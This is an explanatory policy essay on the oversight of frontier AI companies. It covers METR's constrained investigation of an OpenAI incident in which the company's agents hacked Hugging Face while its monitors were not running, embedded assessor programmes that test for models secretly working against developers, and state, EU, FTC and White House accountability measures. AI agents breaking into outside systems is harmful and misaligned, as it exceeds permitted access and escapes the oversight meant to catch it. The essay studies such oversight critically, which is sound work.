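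OpenAI gave the outside auditors about 1,300 records of what individual agents had done, including the agents' unedited reasoning. The auditors also spoke at length with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask for any further data. They also could not run the main model involved, and OpenAI said it had cut off its own researchers' access to that model too.

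OpenAI originally planned a single two-day visit. For the first two visits, the investigators had only about 285 records, which OpenAI had picked out by searching for signs of the break-in. After the investigators pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a much fuller set. To check it, they took 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the records of the agents that had sent them. This convinced them that the set covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. Auditors who can't make such a check have to trust the company to hand over evidence against itself.

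The investigators reached no conclusion about how well OpenAI had overseen its models, because their agreement excluded that subject. It limited them to seven questions, mostly about the agents' behaviour, and ruled out the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation and planned fixes. They also could not examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, although it had found related problems dating from May. Not For Private Gain noted that the most damaging fact about OpenAI's oversight, that its monitors had not run on these tests, came from OpenAI itself.

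OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. METR kept the right to tell readers if this affected its conclusions. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important beyond what the report pointed out. OpenAI did limit the public report to 30 verbatim extracts of the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. OpenAI published its own 37-page account on the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The investigators had not seen that account beforehand, and checking it was outside their remit.

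METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the records. The investigators knew that their report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. METR acknowledged that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions. Refusing a fee does not remove this pressure, because the auditor still needs the company's goodwill to be invited back.

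One commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, posted on the forum LessWrong, argued that it "cannot be called an independent report in any sense". Another pointed out that OpenAI had twice let the investigators return for more data. The first commenter goes too far, since the investigators chose their own methods and told readers what they had been unable to examine. But he was right to contrast their position with that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which can start investigating an American plane crash without the airline's permission.

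### Altman's promise of employee-like access

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as an employee. On 12 September Altman promised evaluators lasting, "employee-like access" to OpenAI. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors ten days later, one of which gives the company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them.

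OpenAI then dismissed three safety researchers, including METR's technical contact for the August investigation. In their open letter, Korbak and colleagues worried that the company would use the dismissals as a reason to give auditors "much more limited access and scope". On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations.

| Assessor | What it will examine | An important limit |
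|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | It works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one type, and later the company's monitoring | The first phase covers only that run |
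| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | It may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

By early December OpenAI had not given any of them the access Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is "not comparable to" an employee's. Its pilot runs six weeks and Apollo's four months, so neither arrangement is lasting yet. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve the company before any substantive conversation, so an employee with doubts about a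 safety test might well keep quiet.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors may ask to speak to other employees. Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the programme and the choice of assessors but agreed that it did not meet the promise. He noted that OpenAI had presented the programme as fulfilling a later agreement with the White House, without mentioning Altman's pledge.

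Altman gave no deadline, so OpenAI can still keep his promise. Transluce expects to return in early 2027 with broader access. Some of Transluce's terms are already better than those of August. Transluce will report publicly which access requests OpenAI refused and send an unredacted report to the Safety and Security Committee. It can also take complaints directly to the committee, which can halt a release. A finding could therefore lead to action even if OpenAI keeps the details from the public.

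### Secrecy and security

Anthropic moved faster and had begun giving a METR team employee-like access by 15 October. Before either company made its pledge, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had all let METR study their most capable internal models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. xAI did not participate.

An auditor with deep access cannot always publish a report that readers can check. METR used its access at Anthropic to study how far AI was speeding up the company's research. It could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR listed the kinds of important evidence it could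 and could not discuss, so readers knew what kinds were missing. They still had to rely on METR's judgment, and METR thought much of the withheld evidence had several plausible interpretations.

AI companies have good reasons for some secrecy. Anthropic points out that details of its safety work could help malicious actors, and that information about its computing power and training methods is commercially sensitive. Publishing a training method could also make the world less safe if it helped a less careful developer catch up. Letting more people into a company's systems also creates more opportunities for theft. Companies can reduce that risk by vetting auditors and making them work on secure computers in the company's offices.

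These concerns justify hiding some evidence, but not letting the company control the verdict. Under their agreement, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. It is harder to decide who should settle disputes about what is confidential. Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, all of whom belong to OpenAI or its Foundation. An outside arbitrator with a security clearance could see the evidence and would have less reason to side with the company.

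### When a voluntary text becomes a legal duty

California's SB 53 lets a large AI developer write its own safety framework, then legally requires the developer to follow it. The main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using very large amounts of computing power. The framework must cover certain subjects, such as how the company identifies dangerous abilities and protects its models from theft. The company may change the framework but must publish and explain any important change within 30 days. It must also report serious safety incidents to the state and may not make materially misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risks. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties.

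| Law | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The state attorney general | $1 million per violation | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The state attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | From January 2027 |
| The EU's AI Act, for general-purpose models | The European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
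| The US Federal Trade Commission Act | The Federal Trade Commission | Usually an order for a first deception, then fines for breaking the order | Already in force for decades |

The first public controversy over SB 53 was about an ambiguous sentence in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it treated as highly capable at cyberattacks. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing the model without safeguards that the framework required. OpenAI answered that the framework required those safeguards only if a model could also work on its own for long periods, and that its tests had not shown that this model could. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous, but told Fortune it was confident it had complied with SB 53. In September, Not For Private Gain still listed the release among its doubts about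 OpenAI.

OpenAI's reading may be correct, but the company wrote the sentence, ran the tests and decided what the results meant. An auditor could check whether the model could work alone for long periods. Only a court could settle what the framework legally required, and no court is known to have considered the question. A company whose duties depend on its own wording can benefit when that wording is unclear.

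The penalty is also small for companies of this size. If skipping a set of tests saved $100 million, a company certain of being caught and fined would still profit unless the court counted at least 100 violations. Embarrassment and legal costs would add to the penalty, but SB 53 is probably more useful for the information it makes companies publish than for its fines.

New York's RAISE Act will do much the same from January 2027. It gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, whereas California usually allows 15 days, and it creates a state office to oversee large developers. The legislature originally passed a much stronger bill that would have prohibited companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if their own frameworks allowed it. Repeated violations would have carried fines of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill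 only after she and legislators agreed to amend it, and the amended law, like California's, holds companies to their own frameworks.

### Europe's code of practice

The EU's AI Act creates duties that do not depend on what a company has promised. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. In July 2025, the European Commission published a code of practice that describes in detail how to do this. Signing the code is voluntary. Companies that sign can show that they comply with the law by following it, and the rest must show this some other way.

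OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act. Meta must still obey the act, but not signing gives it more freedom over how to comply.

The code also combines outside testing with enforcement by a regulator. It normally requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their most powerful models. A company can skip this if it shows that a model is similar to one already known to be safe, or if it searches properly and finds no suitable evaluator. Companies could come to rely heavily on these exceptions, but any company that uses one has to justify it to the regulator, which can demand documents.

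The fines are large enough to affect a commercial decision. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, a full fine of 3% would be $1.5 billion. If the chance of discovery were 50% and the chance of a full fine after discovery were 20%, the expected loss would be $150 million, enough to deter a company from skipping tests to save $100 million. The Commission has had the power to impose these fines only since August 2026, so there is little evidence yet about how often it will do so.

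### Deception and the Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, even through statements no law required them to make. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their choices. The commission often begins by obtaining an order that forbids further deception, and a company that breaks the order can face very large fines. Facebook, now Meta, accepted such an order in 2012 over its privacy promises. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its previous year's revenue, to settle charges that it had broken the order.

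In October 2026 CBS News reported that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating Anthropic and OpenAI for possible violations of consumer protection law (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). The FTC reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and change how it designs its models. The FTC can use a subpoena to get evidence that an invited auditor might never see, though issuing one does not mean that a company broke the law.

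Deception law works best against false statements about the present. For example, "We test every model before release" becomes false as soon as a company skips the tests. Deception law does not solve the problem of time inconsistency, because a company that breaks a promise about the future may have been sincere when it made the promise. The FTC would also struggle to enforce a promise such as Altman's to give evaluators employee-like access, because it would have to show that the promise mattered to people deciding whether to use ChatGPT.

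### Whether penalties make companies promise less

Critics of these laws can argue that a company will write a weaker framework if it can be fined for breaking a strong one. OpenAI's narrower legal framework gives this argument some support, since it leaves out the company's promise to stop developing a critically dangerous model. The framework appeared three months after the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, though no public evidence shows that the dispute led to it.

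A weaker promise can protect the public better if the company is more likely to keep it. Suppose a strict promise would cost $200 million to keep, and the embarrassment of breaking it would cost only $20 million. A company that cares only about money would break it. Now suppose a law led the company to replace it with a modest promise that would cost $30 million to keep, with an expected penalty of $50 million for breaking it. The company would keep the modest promise. The public would lose only if the company's leaders would have kept the strict promise out of conviction.

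Legislators can limit the problem by deciding what a framework must contain. SB 53 lists the subjects a framework must cover but mostly lets the company decide how strict to be, so a weak framework can comply. The EU sets more of the substance. California's ban on misleading statements may also help, because it applies to statements outside the framework too. A company that advertised a strict safety policy while secretly following a weaker one could break the law even if the strict policy appeared nowhere in its framework. As under securities law, it could still avoid that risk by openly dropping the policy.

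### The White House accord

The most recent promises again depend mainly on the companies' goodwill. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the voluntary agreement covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Amazon and Microsoft, which also develop large models, did not sign.

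The accord contained no dates until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company then agreed to do:

- **By 31 December 2026**, form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
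- **By 31 January 2027**, have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and "aim to" hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

Outsiders will easily be able to check whether a company has named an auditor, but judging the audit will be much harder. None of these commitments specifies what the auditor may see or publish, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. OpenAI already presents its November pilot as meeting its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz considered that claim plausible. If it is correct, a company can satisfy the accord without giving its auditors anything close to an employee's access. The standards due in January are the companies' own, so a company could also meet the January deadline with standards that change nothing.

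*Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that the accord sets no penalty for a company that misses the dates. A company could get into legal trouble if it falsely claimed to have hired an auditor, since that might mislead consumers or investors. The government could also retaliate as a customer, as it did against Anthropic, but it punished Anthropic for keeping its limits. A company that ignored the accord while staying on good terms with the White House might lose nothing. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the administration was considering whether to give the accord legal force when the companies signed.
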